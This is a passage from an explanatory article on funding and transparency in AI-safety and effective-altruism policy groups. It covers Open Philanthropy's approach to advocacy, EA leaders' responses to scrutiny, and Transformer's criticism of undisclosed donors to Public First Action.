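Around the time of the political deal on the AI Act, some effective altruists complained that Open Philanthropy was too wary of advocacy, campaigns and lobbying, the opposite of what outsiders suspect. They suspected that its grants, and the culture around them, had pushed people into research when public argument might have done more, for example in the fight over whether the Act should cover foundation models. They also noticed that it didn't seem to fund several of the most visible advocacy groups and hadn't explained why.

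An Open Philanthropy employee replied that the organisation was quite keen on advocacy but had needed time to hire people who could judge it. The employee also doubted that the people doing policy research in Brussels should have switched to public campaigning.

This exchange makes it harder to believe that Open Philanthropy was running a lobbying campaign in Brussels, as do its published European grants, which went to training. But the complaint also supports the critics in another way, because it shows that people inside the movement believed one funder's preferences had shaped what a whole field chose to work on, without any instructions. AlgorithmWatch worries about the same kind of influence, though it would like the money to go somewhere else entirely.

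The movement's institutions have answered the wider criticism by promising to explain themselves better. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP in November 2026 that EA's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret them. He sees the scrutiny since the summer as a chance to open up, because people are now curious. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thinks it is good that the movement has no leader or spokesperson, even if this means its story sometimes goes untold.

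Explaining the ideas would help with critics who think effective altruists care more about shrimp than families, but it wouldn't show who funds SaferAI. Robinson's organisation supports the movement but doesn't direct it, so he can't promise disclosure on behalf of groups in Brussels, some of which deny belonging to the movement. Coefficient Giving and Tallinn could do more by requiring every policy group they support to publish its funders and the amounts, which would fill several of the gaps in the table within a year.

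### Hidden donors in an American campaign

In 2026 Transformer, an outlet close to the AI safety field, published *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. It criticised the secrecy around donors to Public First Action, an American group that campaigns for AI safeguards and lists accountability and transparency as its top policy issue.

Public First Action is a type of non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors. It has passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs, which are committees that can spend unlimited sums on election advertising but must disclose who funds them. Their filings name Public First Action as the source of that money, but not the donors behind it. Its only publicly known donor is Anthropic, which gave $20 million on condition that nobody used it to influence federal elections, so the $5.5 million must have come from other donors.

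Public First Action told Transformer that its general policy is not to comment on its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher at Berkeley who openly gave $500,000 to one of the super PACs to counteract the AI industry's political spending, said the arrangement "seems pretty standard". The industry's main super PAC, Leading the Future, discloses all its direct donors, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Transformer noted that the group's disclosure has limits too, since the AI company Perplexity gave it $100,000 through a separate entity.

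Transformer accepts that groups which hold events or run polls arguably have no vital need to name their funders, but it objects when such a group spends money on elections. The Future Society doesn't fund candidates, so this objection would largely not apply to it. EU rules are stricter, since they count a position paper as lobbying, but a group can still satisfy them by naming an intermediary.

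The article doesn't mention who funds Transformer, but the outlet has disclosed elsewhere that FLI funds its publisher. Transformer criticised a campaign on its funder's side of the debate, which counts in favour of its independence. That criticism was fairly easy to make, because FLI refuses Anthropic's money and Public First Action took $20 million of it. An article on why FLI's *Finances* page doesn't mention the Lightcone Foundation would be a harder test.
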